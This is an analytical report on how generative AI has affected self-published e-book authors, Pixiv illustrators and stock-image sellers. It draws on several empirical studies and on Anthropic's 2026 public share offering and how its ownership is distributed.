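Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search page to count new English-language e-books in 30 categories. About 100,000 came out each month until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, monthly releases grew ninefold for travel, fivefold for self-help and threefold for romance, but only about 30% for general literature and fiction. According to FlowingData (2026), Amazon said that its internal metrics did not show a tripling, but would not share its figures.

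To find out how many of the new books involved AI, Reimers and Waldfogel took 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They counted a book as an AI book if Pangram found any AI text in the preview. The table applies their yearly AI shares to their counts of new books:

| Year | New e-books | With AI text | Without AI text | Readers' gain from AI books |
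|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.3 million | almost none | 1.3 million | – |
| 2023 | 1.8 million | 0.4 million | 1.4 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.8 million | 0.6 million | 1.2 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.1 million | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | 7.2% |

AI books therefore account for nearly all of the growth, and people kept writing books without AI. The last column shows the estimated amount that AI books added to consumer surplus, the value that readers get from a year's new books beyond what they pay. In 2025, AI books more than doubled the number of new titles but raised this value by only 7.2%, because most of them have few readers.

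### More decent books, but no better bestsellers

Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's readership by how many customers had rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average score was about 0.2 stars lower.

The average new book therefore attracted fewer readers, but the number of moderately popular books rose. Suppose a category used to get 1,000 new books a month, of which 300 found a reasonable audience, and now gets 3,000, of which 400 do. The share that finds an audience has dropped from 30% to 13%, but readers have 100 more books worth choosing. Reimers and Waldfogel found that in categories where releases grew faster, new books ranked below the top 200 each month became more popular than before, but the top 200 did not.

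New authors use AI much more than returning authors do. In eight narrower categories, such as economics and romantic fantasy, more than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of the books by returning authors. Among returning authors, those who had been less successful before 2023 were more likely to use it.

This explains most of the difference in popularity. In these eight categories, AI books received about 78% fewer ratings than other books in 2025, but only about 29% fewer when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. The gap between AI and other books also narrowed from year to year. This was probably because the technology improved rather than because authors gained experience, since those who had already published several AI books did not do clearly better with the next one. So AI has helped many newcomers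 publish, but using it did not bring authors more readers per book. This is weak support for the catch-up hypothesis, which requires newcomers to gain on incumbents in earnings.

The newcomers did not drive incumbents out either. Reimers and Waldfogel followed everyone who had published a first book in these categories between 2010 and 2022, and compared their output with that of earlier authors at the same career stage. This relative output was steady until mid-2023 and rose above its earlier level from 2024. The researchers counted the books published by each year's debut authors as a group, so authors who gave up would have lowered the figure. But the figure does not measure earnings, and authors can publish more while earning less.

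### What self-published novels earned

Chakrabarty and colleagues had sales data from one of the five largest publishers. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, thrillers and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. To remove books with almost no sales, they left out titles that had never reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking. They obtained the full text of the remaining 14,419 books and ran every chapter through Pangram.

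| Share of the text that Pangram flagged | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% ("light") | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The sales and revenue figures cover each book's launch window, meaning any advance orders plus roughly the first 90 days on sale. A book with no AI text earned about twice as much as one with substantial AI text. Of the 5% of books that sold best at launch, 73% had no AI text and 10% had substantial AI text.

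These averages cover a period of rapid change. Books with substantial AI text accounted for almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Their share of the top 25 places also grew in every genre. By that quarter, books with light or substantial AI text together held about 40% of those places.

The "top 25" here means the 25 best-ranked books in the sample for each genre, not Amazon's own bestseller list. Authors who avoid AI did not lose every place that went to an AI book. If an established novelist starts drafting with AI and stays in the top 25, the share of books without AI text falls, but the same person still earns the money.

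Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that books without AI text held about 88% of the top places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, and about 63% in those with the most. Some of this difference is expected, because AI books will usually hold more of the top places when they make up more of all books. The figures confirm that some AI books sell well, but we can't tell from them how much other authors lost.

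### Why the growth figures exaggerate

In the study, the number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Average revenue per book therefore fell 54%. An average of $1,000 at the start, for example, would have fallen to about $460.

But the sample contains only books released since January 2023. In the first quarter it therefore had only brand-new books, as if nobody had published a novel before. Three years later it had 13 quarters' worth of books, most of them past their best months. A market in which nothing changes would show a similar pattern:

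1. Each quarter, authors release 100 new books. Each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later quarter.
2. In the first quarter, 100 books earn $100,000, or $1,000 each.
3. In the 13th quarter, the 100 newest books earn $100,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $240,000. The number of selling books has grown 13-fold and revenue 3.4-fold.
4. Revenue per selling book is now $340,000 divided by 1,300, or about $260. It has fallen by 74%, though every new book earns exactly what new books always earned.

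With these made-up sales, revenue per book falls further than it did in the real data, so the 19.2 and 8.9 figures can't establish that AI books reduced anyone's earnings. The total number of books released in the sample grew 38.3-fold. It would have grown 13-fold at a constant publishing rate, so only the remaining factor of about three reflects faster publishing.

Comparing launch windows avoids this problem because it sets each book's first three months against the first three months of earlier books. Launch revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genres between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight. The second result matters more because it shows that the many poorly selling AI books weren't the only reason the average fell.

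Differences between the authors who adopted AI and those who didn't probably strengthen this second result. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors are more likely to adopt AI, so the authors who still write without it should be a more successful group than before. Their average revenue should have risen if nothing else had changed.

It is less certain that AI caused the fall. Launch revenue for books with and without AI text rose in 2024, then fell in 2025, although AI books multiplied in both years. Human authors added to the competition too, publishing about 8% more new books without AI text in 2025 than in 2023, by Reimers and Waldfogel's figures. Readers may also have spent less on new self-published fiction for other reasons.

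Chakrabarty and colleagues' main argument against a general slump is that launch revenue for books without AI text rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the group of genres that AI reached latest and least. This fits their explanation, but a fashion for fantasy novels would produce the same result. One exception among only eight groups of genres isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

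### How both studies can be right

An author who used to publish two books a year, earning $10,000 each, might now publish three, earning $6,000 each. Reimers and Waldfogel would record a 50% increase in output, and Chakrabarty and colleagues a 40% fall in revenue per book. The author's annual income would fall from $20,000 to $18,000, but neither study measures authors' total income. In the *Fortune* article *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, Rogelberg (2026) describes AI books as coming at the expense of human authors' pay. The evidence for this is about revenue per book, and some authors may have made up the loss by publishing more.

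The two teams also seem to disagree about how well books without AI text are doing. Reimers and Waldfogel found that such books received about as many ratings in 2025 as earlier ones had. But their data covered all kinds of e-books, including non-fiction and books from traditional publishers, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues looked almost entirely at self-published fiction. Ratings also reflect readership rather than revenue, so a novelist who cuts a book's price from $4.99 to $2.99 might keep the same number of readers but lose 40% of the revenue.

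Ratings are also a slow and imprecise measure of sales. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the correlation between a book's ratings and its sales was about 0.6 after seven months, where 1 would be a perfect match. They estimated how many ratings each book would have after six years, but had only a few months of data for books from late 2025, so a recent fall in sales might not show up yet.

The launch figures are therefore better evidence about self-published novelists, and the ratings about the whole market. Together they suggest that it has become harder to earn money from each self-published novel, and that established authors have so far responded by writing more rather than leaving.

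### What detectors and pen names hide

Both studies depend on Pangram. Its maker reports that the version used for the novels wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts and misses 0.14% of AI texts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. If an author heavily rewrites a novel drafted by AI, it may pass as human.

Even if the detector wrongly flags only 0.04% of human passages at random, about 8% of entirely human novels with 200 passages would have at least one false flag and land in the "light" group. That group may include a fair number of authors who never used AI. The "substantial" group is much less likely to include them, because the detector would have to wrongly flag more than 50 of the 200 passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried cutoffs from 10% to 50%, and the AI books had a smaller share of revenue than of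 titles at every cutoff.

Reimers and Waldfogel used previews of only 1,000 words, so they missed any AI text that began later in a book. But Pangram flagged almost none of the books from before ChatGPT, which suggests that false alarms are rare. They put the AI share of all new books in 2025 at over half, much higher than the 20% in the sample of novels. The difference is mainly because they included non-fiction, where AI is more common, and books that never sold.

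Readers also can't easily tell which books contain AI text, and a newcomer who writes every word has no reliable way to prove it to a stranger. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text but doesn't pass this on to customers, and readers weren't told whether any of the 14,419 novels contained AI text. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) reports that the disclosure rule has stayed the same since September 2023, and that in 2026 Amazon limited new titles to two per format a week. That limit still allows 104 e-books a year.

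Pen names cause another problem, because both teams identified authors by the name on the book. According to Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the novelist Coral Hart used AI to publish more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. In the data, Hart could look like 21 modestly successful newcomers. If one person earns $210,000 split equally across 21 names, the figures show 21 authors earning $10,000 each. Pen names therefore usually make income look more equal than it is, although several people can also share one name.

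Hart told the *Guardian* that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a new book at least once a month, and that some authors hire more than a dozen ghostwriters (Slashdot, *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions*, 2026). Before AI, only authors with money could keep up that pace for long. AI has made that pace affordable for people without savings, but an author who writes one careful book a year may find it harder to be noticed.

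### A shared pool of money

Many self-published authors earn much of their income from a subscription service rather than from sales. Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, renamed Kindle+ in October 2026, costs $11.99 a month in the US and lets subscribers read as many enrolled books as they like. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* explains that the company sets aside a fund each month and divides it among authors according to their share of all the pages subscribers read, counting a page only the first time a subscriber reads it.

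In an example from Amazon that Authorlink quotes, the fund is $10 million and subscribers read 100 million pages. An author whose 100-page book gets 100 complete readings has 10,000 of those pages and earns $1,000. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others show what could happen when AI books join:

| | Fund | All pages read | This author's pages | This author's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
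| Before AI books | $10 million | 100 million | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| Subscribers read 25 million extra pages of AI books | $10 million | 125 million | 10,000 | $800 |
| The same, but Amazon adds $2.5 million | $12.5 million | 125 million | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| Subscribers read AI books instead of others | $10 million | 100 million | 8,000 | $800 |

In the second row, the author loses a fifth of their income without losing any readers. This can't happen with ordinary sales, where another author's book can reduce an author's income only by taking away buyers.

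So far, Amazon has added enough money to the fund to prevent it. According to Written Word Media, a book marketing company, the fund grew from $47.9 million in January 2023 to $58.1 million in June 2025, while pay per page in the US stayed between about 0.40 and 0.46 cents. These figures imply that subscribers read roughly 20% more pages, but the number of new e-books per year rose by about 75% between 2023 and 2025. So subscribers probably read fewer pages of the typical enrolled book, while its pay per page held up, as in the last row.

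Chakrabarty and colleagues found some support for this. Books without AI text had a smaller lead over books with substantial AI text in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. The difference was about 8.5 percentage points of sales. A subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown author's book, which helps all newcomers, including those who use AI. But the genres differ in other ways, and the researchers don't attribute the smaller lead to the subscription. Their sales data also don't separate purchases from subscription reading, so their revenue figures may differ considerably from what authors received.

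A change in October 2026 will put more pressure on the fund, because Amazon now also uses it to pay for audiobook listening. Amazon explains that enrolling an e-book automatically enrolls any audiobook of it narrated by Amazon's AI voices. In *Kindle+ for Authors*, Caron (2026) calculates that one complete reading of an 80,000-word novel pays about $1.56. At that rate, an author needs more than 19,000 complete readings to earn $30,000. Caron worries that listening will lower the rate, and reports that Amazon has told some authors it is adding money for audio, without saying how much or for how long.

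Music streaming services also usually pay from shared pools, but AI has so far taken much less of their audience. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, such as plays by bots. But Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so the low share doesn't show what listeners would choose if they weren't told which tracks were AI-generated. Streams also include decades of older music, whereas the book study counted only titles released since 2023, so a study of all e-book sales would find an AI share smaller than 20%.

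### Did income become more concentrated?

Nobody has published the share of all self-publishing income that goes to the top authors each year, which would answer this question. The two studies offer partial evidence, and it suggests different answers.

Among authors who use AI, a minority produce most of the books. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names after their first book with substantial AI text, and 385 released another. The most productive quarter of these wrote 60.5% of the group's later AI books. The Gini coefficient for the group's output was 0.48, well below the roughly 0.7 for UK authors' writing income, but the number of books is a poor guide to income. The researchers also say that 287 of the 385 raised their output after adopting AI, but this includes names with no earlier books in the sample, for whom any second book counts as an increase.

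Readers spent $1.7 million in a year on the top author's AI books, with only eight titles averaging more than $200,000 each. The most successful single book brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies. These figures are what customers paid, before Amazon took its share. Hart's romances, by contrast, sold an average of about 250 copies each. AI seems to allow a few large successes and many small ones, as publishing did before.

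Some of this money may come from language that other authors invented. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched the bestselling books for rare phrases, defined as strings of at least five words that appear in at most five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge collection of web pages. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, and 38% in the 50 top earners without any. The gap is modest, and the method can't show that an AI copied a particular book. The finding is legally relevant because a US judge suggested in *Kadrey v. Meta* that flooding a market with competing books might make it unlawful to train AI on copyrighted ones. If courts accept that argument, authors could claim part of the AI companies' income.

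Early turnover among bestsellers is weak evidence that success became less concentrated, because it probably resulted from the same small initial sample that exaggerated the growth figures. Between one quarter and the next, the share of top-25 books without AI text that kept their place fell as low as 28%, then recovered to about 62%. By the end of the period, 31% of the books entering the top 25 had substantial AI text. The sample had only about 375 books in its first quarter. If 3% of those were science fiction, as in the whole sample, the genre had about a dozen titles, all in its "top 25". As hundreds more arrived, most of the first ones were bound to drop out.

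Income can also be highly concentrated when turnover is high, as it would be if 25 books took most of the money every quarter but the 25 kept changing. High turnover would show that authors can't count on staying at the top, which would weaken cumulative advantage. To test that, researchers would have to follow authors rather than books, because a successful series can keep its author at the top while each volume drops out in turn.

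Even with a complete list of incomes, the answer could depend on whether we measure the share earned by the top tenth of authors or by a fixed number of them. Imagine 100 authors who earn $100,000 between them. Ten earn $7,000 each, 30 earn $800 and 60 earn $100, so the top tenth has 70% of the income. Then 200 newcomers publish AI books that earn nothing. The top tenth is now 30 people, the original ten and 20 of those who earn $800, and its share is 86%. The original authors' incomes haven't changed, and the ten best-paid still have 70% of the total. The top tenth's actual share has probably risen in this way, because hardly anyone reads so many of the new books.

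It is less clear that the best-paid few have gained. Reimers and Waldfogel found that extra releases made books further down the ranking more popular but barely changed the popularity of the top 200 in each category and month. If income follows readership, those top books' share of income should have fallen slightly. This is evidence against the blocked-route hypothesis's prediction that a flood of new titles drives readers towards a few famous names. But the finding concerns newly released books, and readers who feel overwhelmed may turn to older books by authors they already know.

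Amazon could settle the question from its own records, because it pays people rather than pen names and knows what each person earns from sales and from the subscription. It could compare the top 1,000 earners' share of all payments in 2022 and 2026 to see whether the best-paid authors had gained. It could also follow everyone who earned at least $10,000 in 2022 to see what happened to people who were already making at least part of their living from writing.

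## Illustration and stock images: which artists lost most

Illustrators, like self-published novelists, can put work online without anyone's permission. The most detailed evidence on how AI affected them comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied established artists on the site before and after a capable image generator became available. The most prolific illustrators cut their output most, whereas established authors on Amazon published more.

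### Why comic artists are the comparison group

On 3 October 2022, the US company Anlatan added an image generator to its NovelAI service. Users could generate anime pictures from typed descriptions for as little as $10 a month. By November, AI-generated pictures made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. The generator was less suited to comics than to single pictures because it gave a different result each time, so a character's clothes might change from one panel to the next.

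Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists among about 735,000 people who had posted before the launch. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends until then, and anything that affected the whole site should have affected both. Fewer than 0.5% of these artists switched mainly to AI, and newcomers posted about 90% of the AI pictures. The results therefore describe artists who mostly carried on without AI, although some may have used it for sketches.

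Comics are an imperfect comparison because they also faced a little AI competition, which would make the measured effect too small. Viewers may also have tired of AI pictures and turned to comics, which would make the effect too large.

### Who posted less

| Illustrators | Change in monthly uploads, relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Those selling their work | −14.3% |
| Those not selling | −9.4% |
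| Most productive 1% | about −15% |
| Rest of the more productive half | −7% to −10% |
| Less productive half | about +7% |

The most productive 1% of illustrators had posted more than 12 pictures a month, so a 15% fall means about two fewer a month. The median illustrator posted one a month, so a 7% rise adds less than one picture a year.

Artists counted as selling their work if most of their posts linked to a site where they earn money, such as the subscription service Patreon. The 14.3% figure depends heavily on the comparison group. Comic artists who sell work increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists. Illustrators who sell work also did better than other illustrators, by about 6%, but fell further behind their counterparts in comics. The larger loss is real only if illustrators who sell work would otherwise have gained the same 12% over other illustrators.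 Comic artists may have had their own reasons to post more, such as the return of large comics fairs after the pandemic.

The rise among less productive illustrators is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. But they count each artist only up to the month of their last upload. Someone who used to post a picture every three months and quit after posting one in October 2022 is counted as posting one picture in one month after the launch, which looks like an increase. If more illustrators than comic artists quit, the study understates the harm, particularly among occasional artists.

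### Lost attention and changes of subject

Artists on Pixiv show work for free to attract people who might later buy a subscription, a commissioned picture or a book. Viewers bookmark pictures they want to save, so bookmarks are a rough early sign of income. After the launch, monthly bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% relative to comics, depending on the method.

Fewer uploads and fewer bookmarks per picture add up to a large loss. An illustrator who used to post ten pictures that collected 30 bookmarks each would now post nine that collect about 21 each, reducing the total from 300 to about 190.

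Competition from AI pictures probably explains part of the loss. Most art on Pixiv shows characters from existing games and series, and people posting AI pictures strongly preferred some of these. They posted many pictures of the video game *Genshin Impact* and hardly any of *Detective Conan*. For every 10 AI pictures per 100 earlier illustrations of a subject, bookmarks per illustration were about 11% lower and uploads about 1.4% lower. The difference in bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance alone would produce a difference in uploads this large about one time in 13.

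Some artists moved away from competition with AI. Kim and colleagues found that among the 15% of illustrators whose usual tags (the labels that help viewers find a picture) were most popular with people posting AI pictures, the most AI-heavy tags fell from about 20% to 18% of all tags used. Illustrators whose favourite series attracted the most AI pictures began to draw a slightly wider range of series. Some of this might have happened anyway, because people selected for an unusual habit tend to drift back towards the average.

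These results cover October 2022 to March 2023, the first six months of an early tool. Artists had little time to adjust, and later tools gave users much more control over details. Comic artists may since have lost the protection that made them a useful comparison group.

### Losing an audience or holding work back

Artists may post less because fewer people look at their work, but also in protest or to keep it out of AI training data. Lin found in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists on the art site DeviantArt published 21% fewer works, relative to craft artists, after the site introduced an image generator in November 2022. DeviantArt also began including artworks in training data by default, so artists had two reasons to post less.

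Two Chinese art sites provide a clearer test because they took opposite positions on AI within two weeks of each other. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) studies both. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art on 22 February 2023. On 6 March, Lofter launched an AI tool for making profile pictures, then took it offline two days later after protests.

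Artists posted less on Lofter and more on Graffiti Kingdom, but the size of the change depends on the method. One estimate in the study's online appendix implies that uploads to Lofter fell by about 23% in the first month and 45% in the second. By the same method, uploads to Graffiti Kingdom rose by about 19% in the first month, with no clear effect by the third. In the main method, both effects were still detectable after six months.

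Lofter's tool was online too briefly for its pictures to draw audiences away from artists. Huang and colleagues conclude that artists were reacting to what they inferred from the launch about the site's plans. More popular artists cut back more, as did those who also posted on other sites and those who disliked AI. According to a summary by Fu (2026), more productive artists did too. Popular artists may have had more to lose or found it easier to leave because their followers could find them elsewhere.

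Some of Pixiv's most productive illustrators may have held work back for similar reasons. The drop in bookmarks is therefore better evidence of harm than the drop in uploads, because artists can't choose how many bookmarks they get.

### Productive artists and famous ones

Kim and colleagues ranked Pixiv artists by how much they posted, so their top 1% may include few of the site's best-known names. One illustrator may post 15 pictures a month to a few hundred followers, while another posts one that 100,000 people look at.

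In an earlier study of the site, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, Wei and Tyson (2023) reached a different conclusion about who was most at risk. They counted the views and bookmarks of pictures about ten weeks after artists had posted them in May 2023. The typical AI picture got more views than the typical human one, but the human picture that ranked just inside the top 1% had three times as many views as its AI equivalent.

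Attention was also spread more evenly over AI pictures than over human ones. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when attention is more unequal, was 0.64 for views of AI pictures and 0.82 for views of human ones. For bookmarks, the figures were 0.69 and 0.85. Wei and Tyson think this may be because AI pictures vary less in quality. They conclude that AI threatened amateurs more than the most popular artists.

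Both studies can be right, because AI may have hurt artists who relied on posting a lot while sparing those with a loyal audience. Pixiv's rules may have helped the artists with a loyal audience. Since October 2022, the site has ranked AI and human pictures separately and let viewers hide AI pictures, so popular human artists don't have to compete with AI in the rankings. But Wei and Tyson compared pictures at one point in time, and didn't measure whether the most popular artists had lost viewers since the launch.

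Fewer beginners may also have been starting out. About 4% fewer people posted their first human-made picture between January and April 2023 than in the same months of 2022. This comparison has no control group, so it is weak evidence that AI discouraged them.

### What happened to sales of stock images

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists pay a subscription to use. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest marketplaces, which charges the same price for every image and pays the artist 33% of it. The marketplace announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images, and began accepting them about six months later. For copyright reasons, it did not allow AI images of real brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare search terms that were open to AI images, such as "tennis ball", with brand names that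 were not, such as "Starbucks".

The table shows the changes for ordinary search terms, relative to brand names, once the marketplace had opened to AI images:

| Per month | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +89% | −22% |
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| New images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

In their introduction, Goldberg and Lam report smaller rises than the table shows, 78% for new images and 39% for sales, because they treat changes in logarithms as percentages. The table shows the changes after conversion to percentages.

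Customers bought AI images and bought fewer images made without AI. Total sales grew, but the number of sellers grew faster, so average sales per active seller fell by roughly a fifth. The marketplace keeps about two-thirds of each image's price, so it probably gained while the typical seller lost. This fits one part of the owner-gains hypothesis.

Many artists left before they faced any AI competition on the site. The number of sellers offering images without AI fell by about 16% in the six months after the announcement. As on Lofter, artists may have reacted to the competition they expected.

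Customers got slightly better and more varied images. To estimate quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the change to predict from an image's content how likely it was to sell. The average prediction for new images rose about half a percentage point from 49%. Predictions also rose a little for images made without AI, which suggests that the sellers who left had been offering less appealing work. Variety rose about 6% on the main measure, entirely because of AI images.

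Goldberg and Lam measured the concentration of sales by adding up the squares of sellers' percentage shares for each search term, so ten equal sellers would score 1,000 and five would score 2,000. Across all sellers, the score hardly changed from its average of about 1,200. Among images made without AI, it rose by about 540 from an average of 1,400, roughly equivalent to going from seven equal sellers to five.

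The score can rise even if the remaining artists don't sell more images. For example, if two of seven equal sellers leave and the other five sell as many images as before, it rises from about 1,430 to 2,000. Goldberg and Lam also know only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times, so they can't calculate anyone's income.

### Whether new ideas come from a few people

AI might also change who comes up with original work. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, studied 31,076 artists on a site used mainly by hobbyists, from August 2021 to December 2023. They described the subject of each picture in words and placed it on a map, with similar subjects close together. They counted the most unusual pictures, those on the outer edge of the map, as new ideas.

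Among artists who took up AI, the top tenth contributed nearly 35% of the new ideas before image generators arrived. Their share rose after Midjourney's release in 2022, then fell to about 23% by late 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion, which users could adapt. Among artists who didn't use AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30%.

AI users contributed more new ideas in total because they made more pictures. Each picture was less likely to be original than before, and if they had made only as many pictures as other artists, they would have contributed slightly fewer new ideas.

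This supports a modest version of the catch-up hypothesis, in which more people contribute something new because AI lets them try more often. But Zhou and colleagues ranked artists by their contributions over the whole period, so the top tenth aren't necessarily the people who led before AI. They also measured how unusual a picture was, not whether anyone liked it or paid for it.

### What happened to incumbents' incomes

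High output did not protect artists who were already on Pixiv when NovelAI launched. NovelAI made it easy to produce many pictures, which had been the prolific artists' advantage. Artists who joined after the launch and mainly used AI posted about 15 pictures in an average month, more than almost any of the existing artists. Fame may have protected artists better, since a newcomer with an image generator can't copy an audience. But the only evidence for this is that the most popular human-made pictures still drew more attention than AI ones.

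Pixiv could test which artists lost most, because it takes 10% of what artists earn from subscriptions and paid requests on the site and so has records of these payments. It could rank everyone active in September 2022 by uploads and, separately, by followers, then compare how their earnings changed up to 2026. The comparison should include people who stopped posting. Many artists also sell through Patreon or at comics fairs, so tax records would cover more of their income. If famous artists' incomes held steady while those of prolific but little-known artists fell, income would have shifted towards the most famous. If both groups' incomes fell, an established audience would not have protected artists' earnings.

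## The owners: Anthropic's public offering and the shift from pay to capital

Fees for skilled freelancers and revenue per novel have fallen, but the money workers lost may have gone to customers rather than to AI companies. Testing the owner-gains hypothesis therefore requires evidence about the owners. Anthropic provided some in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public and had to disclose its finances and main shareholders.

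### What the market paid

Anthropic (2026) reports that it and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. The total includes extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Without them it was $81 billion, which was already a record. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Those shareholders who sold received about $2 billion of the money, and the company got the rest.

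Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17 (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, 2026). Five days later they fell below the $83 offer price (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026), and that week they reached a low of $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). By 3 December they had risen by two-thirds from that low, touching $123.18 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

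News reports also give different values for the whole company, mostly because they count different shares. Cameron puts it at $1.27 trillion at the first day's close, while *Fortune* puts it at $1.5 trillion at the lower offer price. About 13.3 billion shares existed after the offering, and staff awards and notes held by Amazon could add about 4.4 billion more. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion without these extra shares and $1.7 trillion with them.

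### Who held the shares

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the two companies' stakes from the final prospectus. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports about 240 million shares for each founder, and Cameron reports the staff awards. The other figures in the table follow from these and the number of shares sold.

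| Holder | Shares (billions) | Part of existing shares | Part if awards and notes all became shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94, or 3.48 with its notes | 15% | 20% |
| Google | 1.77 | 13% | 10% |
| Seven founders | 1.68 | 13% | 9% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 | 8% | 6% |
| Other technology companies, private purchase only | 0.19 | 1% | 1% |
| Staff options and other awards | 2.9 | – | 16% |
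| Everyone else | about 6.6 | 50% | 37% |

The last row is large and poorly documented. It includes investment funds, earlier purchases by technology companies and any shares that staff already owned outright. One of the funds, Sound Ventures, invested $435 million and now has a stake worth about $7 billion, according to Cameron. The last column assumes that none of the staff awards had become shares before the offering. Amazon can't convert its notes now, because it may do so only while it owns 12% of Anthropic or less.

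Most of the increase in value came before the public could buy. Amazon and Google together had paid about $51 billion for stakes worth $308 billion at the offer price. Investors who bought at the opening price on the first day were down by a third at the following week's low, but those who held until December made a profit.

Control of Anthropic is also separate from the right to its profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes in most shareholder decisions and no right to profits. Amazon and Google have no votes. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the directors. If the founders gave away all their ordinary shares, their wealth would fall, but the special share would keep its votes.

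Amazon and Google can gain even if Anthropic's shares do badly. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses all the computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also take a fee on sales of Claude through their cloud services, and those sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of what customers pay for AI therefore goes to the owners of data centres and chips.

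### Workers who are also owners

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) estimates that staff held $232 billion at the offer price, or $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. The average overstates what a typical employee held. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, so the typical employee had about $10 million or less. By the same estimate, 600 people had more than $100 million each. If that is right, about a tenth of the staff held at least a quarter of the total, and probably much more.

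Leading AI researchers also receive superstar pay. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival's hiring look desperate. The following month the *New York Times* reported that a 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta. Very few people received offers like these.

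Rosen's theory explains why a company might pay so much. One researcher's idea can improve a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon and Google roughly $28 billion a year for computing. A researcher who cuts the computing needed for the same work by 1% frees capacity worth about $280 million a year, more than Meta's reported four-year offer. Two researchers who each save 0.5% are just as good, but if such ideas are rare, a company can't get them by hiring more ordinary researchers. Rivals can also see who led a successful project and bid for them, as publishers do for a proven author in Terviö's model.

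This is the clearest case of AI increasing inequality among workers in one field, because nobody would have made these offers without AI, but the field is tiny. Much of the pay also comes as shares, so it mixes labour income with ownership. US national accounts generally count an employee's gain from exercising stock options as wages. If Anthropic's staff gained $100 billion from options in one year, workers' measured share of US income would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, though all the money would go to a few thousand people.

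### Workers' share of national income

Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. The other half goes partly to shareholders, but it also includes taxes on production, rents, the earnings of self-employed people, and depreciation, which is the cost of equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. If a firm replaces a staff illustrator with a freelancer paid the same amount, the employees' share falls even though an illustrator still earns the money. Building AI data centres can also lower the employees' share, even if nobody's profits have risen, because their expensive chips lose value quickly.

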